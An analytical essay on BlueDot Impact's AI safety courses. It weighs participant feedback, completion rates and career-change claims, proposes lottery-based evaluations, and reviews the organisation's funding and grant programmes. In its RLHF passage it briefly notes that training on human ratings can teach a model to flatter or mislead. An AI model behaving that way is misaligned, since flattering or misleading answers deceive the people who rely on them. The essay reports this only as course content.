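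BlueDot's experience with mixed groups is more encouraging than Cambridge's, partly because BlueDot chose its participants. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reported an average rating of 4.35 out of 5 for the required material, from 6,118 ratings. Nearly all the very low ratings came from people who found an item too easy or too hard, in about equal numbers, and the same item often drew both complaints. Jones concluded that the level was right and that BlueDot didn't need to split the course by technical skill. That was reasonable for people who had all passed the same admission process, but an open group would probably vary more and make both complaints more often.

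One participant rated a reading poorly for a different reason, saying it was for aspiring researchers, "so I'm the wrong audience". Simpler language wouldn't have helped, since the participant had presumably understood the text well enough to see that BlueDot had chosen it for someone else.

The courses also assume some doubt about AI companies. BlueDot describes AGI Strategy as being for people who have read some essays and doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan. According to the course page, applicants should be "not new to thinking hard" and ready to act. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*, the opening unit of the earlier version, lists *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically* among its readings. A reader who shares the doubt can start work right away, but a civil servant who is undecided might reasonably want to hear from someone who runs such a company.

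Too much agreement was already a problem in 2024. Some activities in the alignment course had participants vote on statements and then argue about them, and Jones found that the groups he studied "agreed probably too much". He looked for more controversial statements, but admitting a few people who doubted the basic case might have worked better. Some participants did seem to disagree about the course's emphasis. When BlueDot Impact interviewed participants in its June 2024 alignment course, as many thought it focused too much on distant risks as thought it focused too much on present ones.

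Arguments against the organisers' view should be required reading for general learners. In Intro to Transformative AI, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* as optional but requires a reading that extrapolates from GPT-4 to AGI. Few people do optional reading. Jones found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to open any one of the further resources on the alignment course. BlueDot could easily move the article to the required list.

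### Hours, and how many people finish

Five hours a week is a lot for someone who doesn't expect the course to lead to a new career. Almost all the people BlueDot interviewed in 2024 were very busy. One had agreed with a manager to spend a day a week on the course as professional development, which few employers would allow. Others did the reading just before the discussion, or listened to it while exercising. The five-day version of AGI Strategy takes five hours a day, so most employees would have to take a week's leave.

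Research on large open online courses shows how easily people drop out when nobody expects them to attend. Jones cited completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week courses and 1–8% for twelve-week courses, and added that later research suggested the rates had fallen between 2012 and 2019. In a 2019 *Science* article on courses from Harvard and MIT, Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found that completion had stayed low despite years of effort to raise it, and that most of the learners were in richer countries. Course providers had once hoped to teach the world for free, but they increasingly turned to credentials and online degrees for professionals, who had a stronger reason to finish and would pay.

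BlueDot kept a much larger share of its participants than open courses do. In March 2024, 74% attended the last discussion before the project phase, up from an estimated 44% a year earlier. But BlueDot counts only the people it admits. If it accepted 28 of every 100 applicants, as it did for alignment in early 2025, and 74% of those attended the last discussion, about 21 of the original 100 would reach that point. If 36% of those admitted submitted a project, as in March 2024, about 10 of the 100 would finish the whole course. Those figures are within or just above the range for open courses.

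This calculation is unfair to BlueDot, since some of the rejected applicants would have finished too. But it shows that a course anyone may join can't be expected to reach a 74% attendance rate, and that the low rates of open courses are partly due to people who only wanted to look around. Someone who leaves after two lectures on automation may have learned what she wanted to learn.

Some evidence also suggests that the format matters, apart from the choice of people. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compared admitted applicants whom assessors had rated a "strong yes" with the others admitted. About 28% of the "strong yes" group were highly engaged, against 30% of the rest, and 14% submitted a high-quality project, against 12%. The "strong yes" group were more likely to earn a facilitator's recommendation (11% against 5%), so the ratings had some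 predictive value. But BlueDot could apparently have admitted fewer top-rated applicants without making its groups less engaged.

Most interviewees said that learning in a group helped them keep going and that they felt they owed it to the others to do the reading. BlueDot invited people who had dropped out to be interviewed, but none replied, so the interviews can't show why the format failed for them.

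General learners would probably benefit from discussion groups as much as recruits do, but they are less likely to commit the time. BlueDot offers them a 90-minute course taken alone or a 25-hour course taken with a group, and nothing in between that includes discussion. A course of three or four evenings would fill the gap, although each group of eight would still need a facilitator, so BlueDot couldn't open it to everyone as it does The Future of AI.

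### Projects, plans and career advice

Participants interviewed in 2024 often had more than one reason for joining the alignment course. Some wanted to move into AI safety, and some to use the ideas in their current work. Others were preparing for the future, wanted to talk about AI more confidently, or were curious. A few had misunderstood what the course was about but stayed because they found it interesting.

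A policy analyst who took the course found it very useful for advising on policy, although it was designed to produce technical researchers. The analyst said that science and technology policy usually moves slowly enough for an analyst to manage without help, but that AI moved fast and much of what people published about it was wrong.

The project suited general learners less well. They worried that it had to involve programming or that they wouldn't have a good idea, and they wanted more information earlier. BlueDot Impact also accepted explanatory articles and policy analyses. These worries may have led some people to drop out. In March 2024, attendance fell from 74% at the last discussion to 54% at the first project meeting, though BlueDot had also moved people into new groups at that point, which several said was a mistake. BlueDot reported that 50% of participants completed projects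 in the June 2024 round, up from 36%. More people may have been willing to do a project once they knew what it could be.

Career advice drew fewer complaints than might be expected. In 1% of responses to the March 2024 survey, participants said the course concentrated too much on careers. In 7%, they named career advice among the most valuable parts of the course, compared with 63% praising the readings and exercises and 50% the group discussions. One person found the course very educational but wrote that the last few sessions, especially the one about careers, "felt out of touch".

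Jones refused to drop the emphasis on careers. He argued that learning about career paths counts as education, and that the course page had told applicants the course was for people interested in technical safety research. The second argument is fair for that course but weaker for AGI Strategy, where BlueDot advertises that teachers and lawyers have taken part. The 1% also doesn't establish what general learners want, since most people with no interest in an AI safety career would not have applied.

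In a September 2024 proposal, BlueDot Impact noted that its alignment and governance courses overlapped by almost two-thirds, and suggested splitting them into a common introduction, shorter specialist courses and a separate project phase. The introduction would be self-paced, with five sessions, no application and automatically graded exercises. BlueDot expected more people to start if they didn't have to wait, apply or commit to three months. Only about half the people who reached its application form through LinkedIn ads applied.

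Some people already working on AI safety had decided against the courses because they didn't want to do a project. Separating the project would let them take a course without one. BlueDot also considered a course on career planning, which could cover available roles, organisations that were hiring and how to write applications. It worried that an open course might make its certificates less impressive, but thought it could deal with this by saying clearly what each certificate meant.

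BlueDot carried out the proposal in pieces. The introductory course it launched that December still had a facilitator and an application form. The Future of AI was open and self-paced, but far shorter than the five sessions planned. BlueDot also made projects a separate course. Career planning is still part of the introductory courses, although the proposal gave a good reason to separate it.

The proposed introduction would also have had participants list several present harms from AI and study one in detail before considering how the risks might grow, but the outline of The Future of AI lists only terrorism, authoritarianism and loss of control under risks. Someone who has lost money to a scam with a cloned voice, or who suspects that software rejected her job application, might find the larger dangers easier to believe if the course began with harms like these.

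BlueDot could solve most of this by making the career unit optional. People who want a job in AI safety would take it, and the others would finish with a project for their current job. The personal plan could easily suit both groups if BlueDot accepted answers like "stay where I am and change how we buy AI systems".

### Newcomers a local group may reach

An organiser of AI safety groups in Hungary argued in 2025 that people in the field were too quick to answer proposals for new courses with "just send people to BlueDot". BlueDot looked mainly for experienced professionals from outside the field, and rejected some promising people. Others had missed a deadline and would have had to wait months. Many people had been grateful for the Hungarian group's online course for one of those reasons.

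The organiser thought a young person was more likely to give AI safety a fair hearing when a friend brought them to a local group, even if volunteers ran the course less smoothly. Experienced professionals, in the organiser's view, would be better off with BlueDot, whose courses feel more formal. Critics replied that newcomers should get the best course available, and that AI safety, apart from governance, isn't a local problem. One researcher reported sending people to BlueDot's reading list more often than to its course. Others pointed out that some people won't take an online course, and that a university class can earn respect that a website can't.

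The case for local groups was mostly about finding future researchers, but it is stronger for people who will keep their jobs. They need someone who knows the local council or the national regulator, rather than an introduction to a recruiter in San Francisco, and a group that will still be there next year. A local group can also meet in a language other than English, while BlueDot required economists to speak English well enough for live discussion. The weakness of local groups is the quality of the teaching, since a volunteer may know little more than the participants.

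Erwan agreed with much of the argument. He wrote that BlueDot was a team of six doing something narrow, and that he would welcome a rival. Anyone may use BlueDot's curriculum if they credit BlueDot, so local organisers don't have to write their own, and they can leave out the career unit.

### A version for people who stay in their jobs

*AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* advertises a version of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course rewritten for people such as municipal planners and economic development officials. It has five 90-minute sessions, each with two hours of preparation adapted from the original, for a total of 17.5 hours compared with the original's 25. The subjects include what happens to a city's tax income if AI displaces office workers, how to judge a state bill on AI, which security standards to require from suppliers, and how to protect public infrastructure from attacks that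 use AI.

The organisers kept BlueDot's material and changed the questions people had to answer with it. This seems right, because an explanation of why AI progress might accelerate is as useful to a city treasurer as to a future researcher, and both can learn it by reading first and arguing about it afterwards. But the treasurer needs questions that help her prepare a budget, not a list of fellowships.

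A microbiologist working on science and innovation in Nigeria had mixed results from BlueDot's own AGI Strategy course. During the course, a vague idea about detecting new diseases from genetic material became a proposal to take samples in rural areas that no monitoring system covers and sequence them in a mobile laboratory. The microbiologist valued the pressure to turn ideas into a project, but felt that BlueDot's community favoured certain kinds of people and places, and had found nobody in biosecurity who was interested. The final task helped a participant who already had a profession and a local problem to work on, but the network, which BlueDot counts among the main benefits, helped much less.

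For general learners, BlueDot would have to change its measure of success more than its teaching. It wants people to move into full-time work on the risks, but a good course for officials would leave them in their current jobs. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* counts 3,245 graduates of The Future of AI, who have completed all its exercises. Their certificates don't help much as a measure, because BlueDot hasn't published how many people started or what the graduates could explain a month later. It also isn't clear whether BlueDot's 10,000 alumni include these graduates. If they do, a large share of alumni may have spent only an hour or two on a course.

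The 2024 interviews contain a better test, although BlueDot used it for another purpose. The interviewer asked participants to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback about eight weeks after they had studied it. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. Most participants gave a correct but vague explanation. They knew that people's ratings shape the model, and that this can teach it to flatter or mislead because people sometimes prefer an answer that only sounds correct. Few could describe the steps between the ratings and the model's behavior.

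That would be a disappointing result of a three-month course for an engineer joining a safety team, but it is most of what an official needs to question a company about its chatbot. BlueDot could ask general learners a question like this a few months after a course, and also ask them for the strongest objection to their own view.

The economist at the finance ministry could take such a course without pretending to want another job. She would need the material on AI progress, the economics papers, and a few other economists to argue with. The hours set aside in AGI Strategy for choosing a path into AI safety would be better spent drafting her forecast chapter, which the group could criticize before the ministry published it.

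## What the courses have been shown to change

The most detailed evidence that BlueDot's courses change careers concerns the people who joined an alignment course in early 2022. Dewi Erwan and Jamie Bernardi ran it a few months before they founded BlueDot, using a curriculum by Richard Ngo. Two years after the course, BlueDot tried to find out where each of those people was working.

### The 2022 alignment course

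According to BlueDot Impact, 450 people applied, 342 received offers, and the course cost roughly £440 per student. The application form asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, experience in AI safety and career plans. BlueDot estimated from the answers that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it counted 123 of them working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than before. It gave the new share as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%.

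To trace careers, BlueDot searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. It did not report how many people answered, or whether its count included PhD students and people living on short grants. The search probably missed some people, such as officials in security jobs, who publish little about their work. The increase may also look larger than it was, because BlueDot used only the application form to judge the starting point but everything it could find to judge the end point.

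The number of people who actually took the course is unknown. BlueDot admitted that in 2022 it did not know who was attending or doing the reading, because facilitators mostly ignored the form for reporting it. The 123 people it called "graduates", who count towards the 36%, may include some who attended one session or none.

BlueDot then divided the 105 new people by what they had written in their applications. Of these, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 intended to do something else or hadn't planned a career. BlueDot compared their plans from January 2022 with what they did afterwards and read their survey answers. It concluded that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety if they hadn't taken the course, but later in the same post it credited the course with all 20.

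People applying to a course on AI safety had good reason to sound keen, so those who admitted on the application form to having other plans were probably telling the truth. For the same reason, some of the 85 may have exaggerated their interest and might have taken ordinary software jobs without the course, in which case 20 is too low.

But 20 could also be too high. ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and AI risk became much better known, so a student with no career plan in January might have become interested anyway. The estimate also relied partly on what alumni told BlueDot, the organisation that had taught them. BlueDot did not publish how many of the 342 had expressed no interest in an AI safety career. If 40 had, the course may have changed the plans of half of them, but if 200 had, it may have changed the plans of only one in ten.

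BlueDot claimed that the course helped the 85 in a different way, by letting them find useful jobs sooner and do those jobs better. If it brought each of them into the field six months earlier, the field gained about 42 years of work. If the 20 would otherwise have stayed out of the field, and each remains for five years, they add 100 years. Saving the 85 a full year each would add nearly as much work as recruiting the 20, but BlueDot did not estimate how much time the course saved.

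### The 100,000 target at the 2022 rates

If BlueDot spent £440 on each of the 342 people, the course cost about £150,000. The table shows the cost per person based on that total, first for everyone who entered the field and then for the 20 alone. It also applies both rates to BlueDot's target of 100,000 people working on AI safety by 2030. BlueDot thought the field had about 2,000 people when it announced the target, so reaching the target would take another 98,000.

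| | Everyone who entered the field | Only the 20 credited to the course |
|---|---|---|
| People | 105 | 20 |
| Share of the 342 offers | 31% | 6% |
| Cost per person | About £1,400 | About £7,500 |
| Participants needed for 98,000 more people | About 320,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Cost of teaching them at £440 each | About £140 million | About £740 million |

The £1,400 figure includes 85 people who were already trying to get into the field, so £7,500 is closer to the cost of each change the course caused. If "most of the 20" meant 15, the cost would be about £10,000. Either amount is small compared with a year's salary. But the £440 covered only one step, and many of these people probably went on to fellowships or degrees that cost far more and that others funded.

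Courses would have to grow greatly to supply all 98,000. Teaching 320,000 people from 2027 to 2030 would mean teaching 80,000 a year, in about 10,000 discussion groups of eight. Jack and Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a job advertisement, describes BlueDot as growing from 3,000 participants a year to more than 10,000. Even at 10,000 a year, BlueDot would need 32 years to teach 320,000 people and about 170 to teach 1.7 million.

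Other programmes also bring people into the field, so BlueDot doesn't have to do all of this. The calculation also assumes that every new person finds an employer, which is doubtful given how few beginners most organisations can take on. It is mainly useful for showing how much the target depends on which entrants are credited to the course. Counting every entrant, instead of only the people the course recruited, cuts the number of participants needed to about a fifth.

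### Why later participants may differ

Even these numbers could be far wrong for the people BlueDot teaches now. The 2022 group took an alignment course when few others existed, and they had two years to find work before BlueDot looked them up. Most of those who entered the field had wanted to before the course. A mid-career economist or hospital manager usually has more to lose by changing jobs than a student choosing a first one. They also take a shorter course, AGI Strategy, which can fit into five days. That leaves little time to reconsider a career or produce work to show an employer.

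Some differences favour the later courses. BlueDot wrote in its follow-up that teaching had improved a great deal since 2022, when the curriculum was a fixed list of readings with a few open-ended discussion questions. Facilitators were so hard to find then that the organisers were sending last-minute messages to people they knew. By the time of the follow-up, BlueDot employed teaching fellows to lead five to ten groups each, after testing them in a mock discussion. It also tracked attendance and broke up groups when too few people came, so that everyone had engaged companions. BlueDot expected these changes to make its current work more effective. They are good reasons to think people learned more, but BlueDot gave no career figures for the improved courses.

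BlueDot's courses have also become harder to get into. It offered places to 76% of applicants in 2022, but by April 2026 it was rejecting most applicants to AGI Strategy and Frontier AI Governance. BlueDot described the governance course as part of a pipeline into the institutions that govern the most advanced AI, and wanted to admit people with a good chance of working in them.

Stricter selection should raise the share of participants who later work in the field. It could also lower the share who do so because of the course, since people about to change jobs will often do so anyway. If BlueDot admitted only people with job offers in the field, nearly all of them would enter it, and the course would be the reason for almost none of them. The 2022 course was easier to enter and admitted people with other plans, the only people BlueDot said it had recruited.

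### What the later job figures count

BlueDot Impact's later claims about careers are single sentences on web pages and in advertisements. In a job advertisement from May 2025, it wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates were in "high-impact jobs". It planned to place another 1,000 in such roles during 2025, and does not seem to have published whether it succeeded. In 2026, it wrote that it had trained over 7,000 people and that "hundreds" of its graduates worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Late that year, it wrote on its technical course page that it had trained over 10,000 people, with "100s now working on making AI go well".

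| Claim | People taught | People in relevant work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up of the 2022 course | 342 offered places | 123, roughly full-time on AI safety | 36% |
| Job advertisement, May 2025 | About 5,000 "trained" | About 1,000 in "high-impact jobs" | 20% |
| Jobs site, 2026 | Over 7,000 "trained" | "Hundreds" at three named organisations | About 3–14% |
| Technical course page, late 2026 | Over 10,000 "trained" | "100s" working on "making AI go well" | About 2–10% |
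| Home page, November 2026 | "Graduates", number not given | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | 25% |

The ranges in the table assume that "hundreds" means anything from 200 to 999. The number of alumni in useful jobs is unlikely to have fallen between 2025 and 2026, while BlueDot taught thousands more people, so BlueDot probably counted different things. The 2025 advertisement covered AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity, and a high-impact job could be in any of them, while "making AI go well" sounds narrower.

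The size of the field also suggests that the definition used in 2025 was broad. Later that year, BlueDot Impact counted about 2,000 people in the field. If all 1,000 graduates were among them, half the field had taken a BlueDot course. That is possible, since many people in AI safety have taken one, but it is more likely that some of the 1,000 were working on pandemics or in general policy jobs.

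The total may also include people who had those jobs before they took a course. In 2022, 18 of the 123 people working in the field were already in it before the course. The 2025 figure counts graduates by where they were working, and BlueDot did not say how many had moved into the field afterwards.

If the 5,000 people included the 342 from 2022, and the 1,000 jobs included their 123, then the other 4,650 or so people had about 880 jobs, a rate of 19%. That is about half the 2022 rate, even though the definition looks broader. Many of these other participants had finished only months earlier, so the gap would probably narrow with time. Still, the difference suggests that the share of later participants who enter the field may not reach a third.

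The most prominent figure is BlueDot Impact's claim on its home page that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, so the term could cover a permanent job, a three-month fellowship, a new project with a small grant, or a promotion in the person's old profession.

Twenty-five percent of all 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. In October 2026, Erwan estimated the whole field at two to three thousand people, and BlueDot's course page mentions only hundreds of alumni. The figures can't all be true if "graduates" means everyone who has taken a course and "impactful" means full-time work on AI safety.

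The 25% may cover a smaller group of graduates, which could explain part of the difference. Suppose BlueDot admits 100 people, 75 finish, and 40 of those answer a survey six months later. If ten report a new role, BlueDot could say that 25% of the graduates who replied had found one, even though only 10% of the people it admitted were known to have done so. Graduates who found a new role are also more likely to answer. BlueDot has not said whether the 25% comes from a survey or how many people it covers.

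The number of people "trained" may include some who didn't finish a course, since BlueDot Impact says on its *About us* page only that over 10,000 people "have taken" its courses. If the total also includes the 3,245 graduates of the 90-minute course The Future of AI, the longer courses have taught fewer than 7,000 people, and the share of those people in AI safety jobs would be about one and a half times what the table suggests.

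BlueDot also lists the employers of its alumni, including NATO, the United Nations and OpenAI. The list is evidence that people at these places have taken the courses, but not that anyone got a job there as a result. Somebody already at NATO might well take a course on AI governance. A newcomer would learn more from knowing how many people BlueDot admitted in one year, how many of them it could trace, and how many had since started a paid job in the field.

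### Context Week

Employers had told BlueDot that capable people often lacked context, meaning a broad understanding of AI safety and of who is doing what. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes an experiment in teaching this in person to 24 people over four days, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, at Lighthaven, a residential venue in Berkeley, California. Some participants were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. The event gave BlueDot a chance to measure a smaller group closely.

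Participants read primary sources on what AI can do and how it could cause harm, and discussed them in small groups. In some debates, the organisers assigned each person a position to defend, a good way to make people take seriously a view they don't hold. Participants also wrote about futures they would like to see, compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI, and discussed the organisations working on it. Facilitators and practitioners gave them advice in private conversations. By the end, each participant had drafted a memo setting out career options, open questions and possible next steps.

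A week after the event, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman described it on BlueDot Impact's blog, in a post titled *Can you teach context?*, as an experiment in helping people understand AI safety and decide how to contribute. That was too soon to know whether anyone had followed through on a memo. BlueDot has published no figures on what participants learned or where they went next, and its page for the event says only that the experiment has concluded.

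Even a full follow-up of only 24 people would leave a lot of uncertainty. If six of them found a new role within six months, the rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 45%. A follow-up would also need to count people already working in AI safety separately, because finding a new job in the field is a different outcome from entering it.

The memos could have answered the question in the post's title more directly if participants had written one on the first morning and another on the last day, and experienced people had marked both without knowing which came first. Twenty-four pairs would be enough to detect a large improvement. BlueDot could do this if it runs the event again.

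### People who kept their jobs

The 2022 follow-up covered 123 people and left out the other 219. Some of those left out may have given up on AI after two sessions, while others may have used what they learned every week in a ministry, a newspaper or a software company. BlueDot looked only for people working on AI safety, so it would have counted a civil servant who stayed in their job and wrote a better rule the same as someone who did none of the reading.

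All the later claims about jobs have this gap. There appear to be no published figures on how BlueDot's courses changed the work of people who kept their jobs, including the economists who took the course written for them. A few people have given individual accounts, such as the policy analyst who found the alignment course useful for advising on policy, but people the course didn't help had less reason to give an interview.

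BlueDot has published nothing about what graduates of The Future of AI learned or did. It said in its 2025 job advertisement that it planned to bring AI safety education "to millions" that year, but the course has only 3,245 graduates.

The training organisation ML4Good has also recently taught people who were expected to return to the same jobs. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day residential seminar held that September in East Sussex, England. ML4Good ran it with EquiStamp for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals from 12 jurisdictions. The organisers looked for people who were already responsible for such work in their organisations and had little or no previous contact with AI safety events. Participants followed an AI system from training and testing to its use as an agent, and at each stage discussed problems from their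 own work, such as how to buy AI systems and how to tell when a supplier's safety promises fail.

Hernandez, who built a responsible AI programme at a company part-owned by the consultancy Accenture, argues that professionals inside ordinary firms can push AI companies towards safety by writing stricter contracts and examining suppliers more closely. The European Union has no leading AI company, but it is a large market, so its buyers have some power. This is still a theory, and Hernandez helped run the seminar. A year later, the organisers could ask the 19 for the contract terms they use and check whether any had changed.

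### How BlueDot could measure the effect

None of BlueDot's figures include a comparison with similar people who didn't take the course. BlueDot could have made a rough one in 2024 with little extra work, by searching in the same way for the careers of the 108 applicants, out of 450, to whom it made no offer for the 2022 course. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average, so the difference between the groups would probably have exaggerated the course's effect, but it would have set a rough upper limit on it. If 20% of the rejected applicants had entered the field, the course could account for at most about 11 of the 31 percentage points.

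A lottery among borderline applicants would give much better evidence of the courses' effects. BlueDot would score applications as usual, admit the best, reject the worst, and draw lots for the rest. One or two years later, researchers who didn't know who had won a place would look up everyone in the draw. They would count all the winners, including those who never turned up, because dropping the no-shows would mean comparing only the keenest winners with all the losers.

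BlueDot would lose little by doing this. It has to turn away some borderline applicants anyway, and in March 2024 the admitted applicants it had rated highest were no more engaged than the others.

The 2022 figures give an idea of how many people a lottery would need. Leaving out the 18 who already worked in the field, 105 of 324 people (32%) entered it. If BlueDot was right that 20 of them entered because of the course, about 26% would have entered without it. A study would need around 850 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual standard of statistical significance. BlueDot was teaching about 3,000 people a year, according to Jack and Jill, so if it rejected about half of its applicants, it received around 6,000 applications a year. If a quarter of those were borderline, a lottery among them would include enough people in a little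 over a year.

The result would apply only to borderline applicants, and the course might do more or less for the strongest ones. Losers could reapply the next month or read the material online, which would shrink the difference between the groups, or rejection might discourage some of them, which would widen it. When jobs are scarce, a winner may take a post that another good candidate would have filled. This would be counted as a success for the course, although the field would be no larger.

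BlueDot might be able to get an answer from its records, without waiting until 2029 for the results of a two-year study that starts in 2027. It already assesses applications against fixed criteria, so if it has kept the scores, it could compare people who just passed with people who just failed. The two groups should be very similar, except that one took the course. This method needs several times as many people as a lottery, but BlueDot has turned away thousands.

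Measuring what people learn takes far fewer participants than measuring effects on their careers. BlueDot could, for example, offer an evening course for officials and assign places by lottery. Two months later, it could show a company's safety claim to both those who got a place and those who didn't, and have them write down what they would ask the company. Assessors would mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. If the course raised scores by half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average person and someone at the 69th percentile, about 65 people in each group would be enough to detect the effect, so BlueDot would need to run about eight discussion groups.

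The Future of AI course needs a different kind of evaluation because anyone can start it at any time. BlueDot could randomly choose half of the people who sign up and ask them, before they begin, to explain how AI systems learn. It could ask the other half the same question a month later. It would have to contact everyone in the second half, including those who quit after ten minutes. Otherwise, the course would appear to work just because the least interested people had left.

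## What BlueDot's spending says about its priorities

BlueDot has published little about the effects of its courses but a good deal about its money and staff. In 2026 it became a grant-maker as well as a teaching organisation. By the end of the year it had awarded $12.6 million in grants, nearly all of it since January, and had probably spent less on teaching.

### Where the money came from

BlueDot Impact reports on its website that it raised $5 million in 2024, $25 million in 2025 and $71 million in total by late 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures closely match two grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which mostly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) puts the first grant at about $4.98 million over two years. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the second at $25.6 million over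 three years.

Open Philanthropy had also given about $389,000 in June 2023, and Good Ventures lists another $1.54 million from that July. The four grants add up to $32.6 million. In late 2025, BlueDot Impact wrote that it had raised $34 million since 2022, so one funder had supplied about 95% of its money. By September 2026, BlueDot had raised another $37 million. Coefficient Giving supplied part of that, but it isn't clear who gave the rest.

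Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2023 and 2024 grant descriptions that BlueDot ran "online courses aimed at helping people increase the impact of their careers". In 2025 it wrote that BlueDot's mission was to build the workforce needed to navigate transformative AI safely. It made all of the grants from a budget for increasing the number of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

The earlier description leaves some room for general education, since an official can increase the impact of her career without leaving her job, but the word "workforce" leaves less. In its 2024 appeal, BlueDot Impact asked donors for $5 million to train influential decision-makers in government and industry. Open Philanthropy gave almost exactly that amount two months later, though its description mentions careers but not decision-makers. These are one-sentence summaries, so the difference in wording is only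 a hint about what the funder wanted.

### How BlueDot came to give grants

In the 2024 appeal, BlueDot planned to spend new money on teaching. It wanted to train about 3,000 people that year and 5,000 the next, design five to ten new courses in 2025, and build software for the roughly 100 student groups that ran their own versions of its courses. The only money it mentioned for participants was cash prizes for the best projects.

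The change began in 2025, when BlueDot launched AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund for founders. Within two months it had given out $130,000 for a tool that estimates risk for AI insurance and for work to improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The course had attracted 15 founders, who had raised about $50 million in total.

BlueDot Impact's first incubator week began as an in-person version of its AGI Strategy course, to which it had invited seven people. On the first day, staff realised they were running something closer to an incubator. They hoped to find at least one pair of co-founders, but it was already clear that none of the seven would start something together. BlueDot decided to screen people more carefully and encourage them to apply in pairs. It wrote that the AGI Strategy course would "remain our primary feeder" and that staff would interview the participants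 with the best problem statements.

Later rounds seem to have gone better. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who pays for AI safety work, reports 50 participants in past incubator weeks and more than $10 million raised from outside funders. BlueDot now offers up to $200,000 to people whose pitches it backs.

Small grants began as a way to pay participants' research costs. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* limited them to people who had taken that one course. By April 2026, BlueDot had made 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000, an average of about $650, mostly to course participants and facilitators doing technical research. Others included $4,800 to AI Safety Poland for meetups and $8,000 to a person who left a startup programme to test an idea for an AI safety company. BlueDot considered these among its best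 grants and widened the programme to cover events, travel and community building.

The programme then grew quickly. An earlier 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecast that BlueDot would give away $4 million that year. By 1 November it had given more than twice that. The table shows the four grant programmes at the end of 2026, based on BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. The last column divides the average grant by $700, BlueDot's 2024 estimate of the cost of teaching one student.

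| Programme | What it pays for | Awarded | Average grant | Students taught for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants (up to $20,000) | Projects, events, travel, tests of an idea | $4.3M in 1,359 grants | $3,200 | 5 |
| Career Transition Grants ($20,000–$200,000) | Full-time moves into AI safety or biosecurity | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 | 90 |
| Media Grants ($20,000–$200,000) | Journalists, writers and creators | $0.8M in 11 grants | $73,000 | 104 |
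| Seed Grants ($20,000–$200,000) | New projects and organisations | $1.5M in 19 grants | $79,000 | 113 |

The four programmes add up to $11.9 million, which leaves about $0.7 million of the $12.6 million unexplained. BlueDot may have given the remainder to incubator teams.

The career grants are the largest item. Coefficient Giving had its own programme for people changing careers, and in May 2026 it began assessing applications jointly with BlueDot. In September it handed the programme over to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. Some of BlueDot's growth as a grant-maker therefore came from taking over an existing programme.

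### Staff and buildings

BlueDot had five staff in late 2025. A few months later, BlueDot Impact's *Work with us* advertised jobs on a team of seven that had "just raised $25M". By October 2026 BlueDot had 20 staff and planned to employ about 50 within a year.

Of the 20 people on BlueDot's staff list, seven work on courses, five on grants and special projects, and two on in-person programmes. Two work in "talent investing", which presumably means finding promising people and backing them. The other four are in leadership and operations. On 1 November, Manifund found nobody on the list with a grants title. By the end of the year, BlueDot had a head of grants and a lead for each of the two largest programmes.

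BlueDot is also building a campus for more than 200 people in downtown San Francisco. According to BlueDot Impact's *Programs*, some of them will attend the Deep Field Fellowship there, a full-time program from February to March 2027 that is meant to provide years of AI safety context in eight weeks, with flights, housing and food paid for.

BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of its costs across these activities. Grants may not be its largest expense for long, because it sets salaries by comparison with those at San Francisco technology companies. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, 50 employees would cost $12.5 million a year, about as much as all the grants it has made so far.

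### What a student costs and what a grant costs

At $700 a student, the $12.6 million in grants would have paid to teach 18,000 people, many more than BlueDot has trained since it began. If BlueDot taught 3,000 to 10,000 people in 2026, teaching cost it $2.1 million to $7 million. These figures are rough because the cost per student is a two-year-old forecast from when BlueDot was still based in London.

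A large grant doesn't necessarily mean BlueDot values the recipient more than 90 students, because supporting someone who leaves a job costs far more than giving students something to read. The Future of AI could reach a million learners without adding much to BlueDot's spending.

BlueDot's choices after its funding suddenly grew are more revealing. It could have run the economics course for 100 people for about $70,000, close to the size of one career grant, but it had most likely stopped running those groups by February 2026. A lack of money can't have been the reason. BlueDot had very few staff at the time, and someone had to choose what they worked on.

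The grants are harder to justify by cost alone. The 2022 alignment course cost about £7,500 for each career change that BlueDot credited to it, and the average career transition grant is over six times as much. But that course left people to find money for the next step themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* tells the story of Alexandra Souly, a software engineer at Microsoft who decided to change careers after a BlueDot course. A grant let her leave her job and paid for a master's degree in machine learning, and she later joined the UK AI Security Institute. (Coefficient Giving calls the course AGI Strategy, but she must have taken an earlier one, since AGI Strategy began in 2025.)

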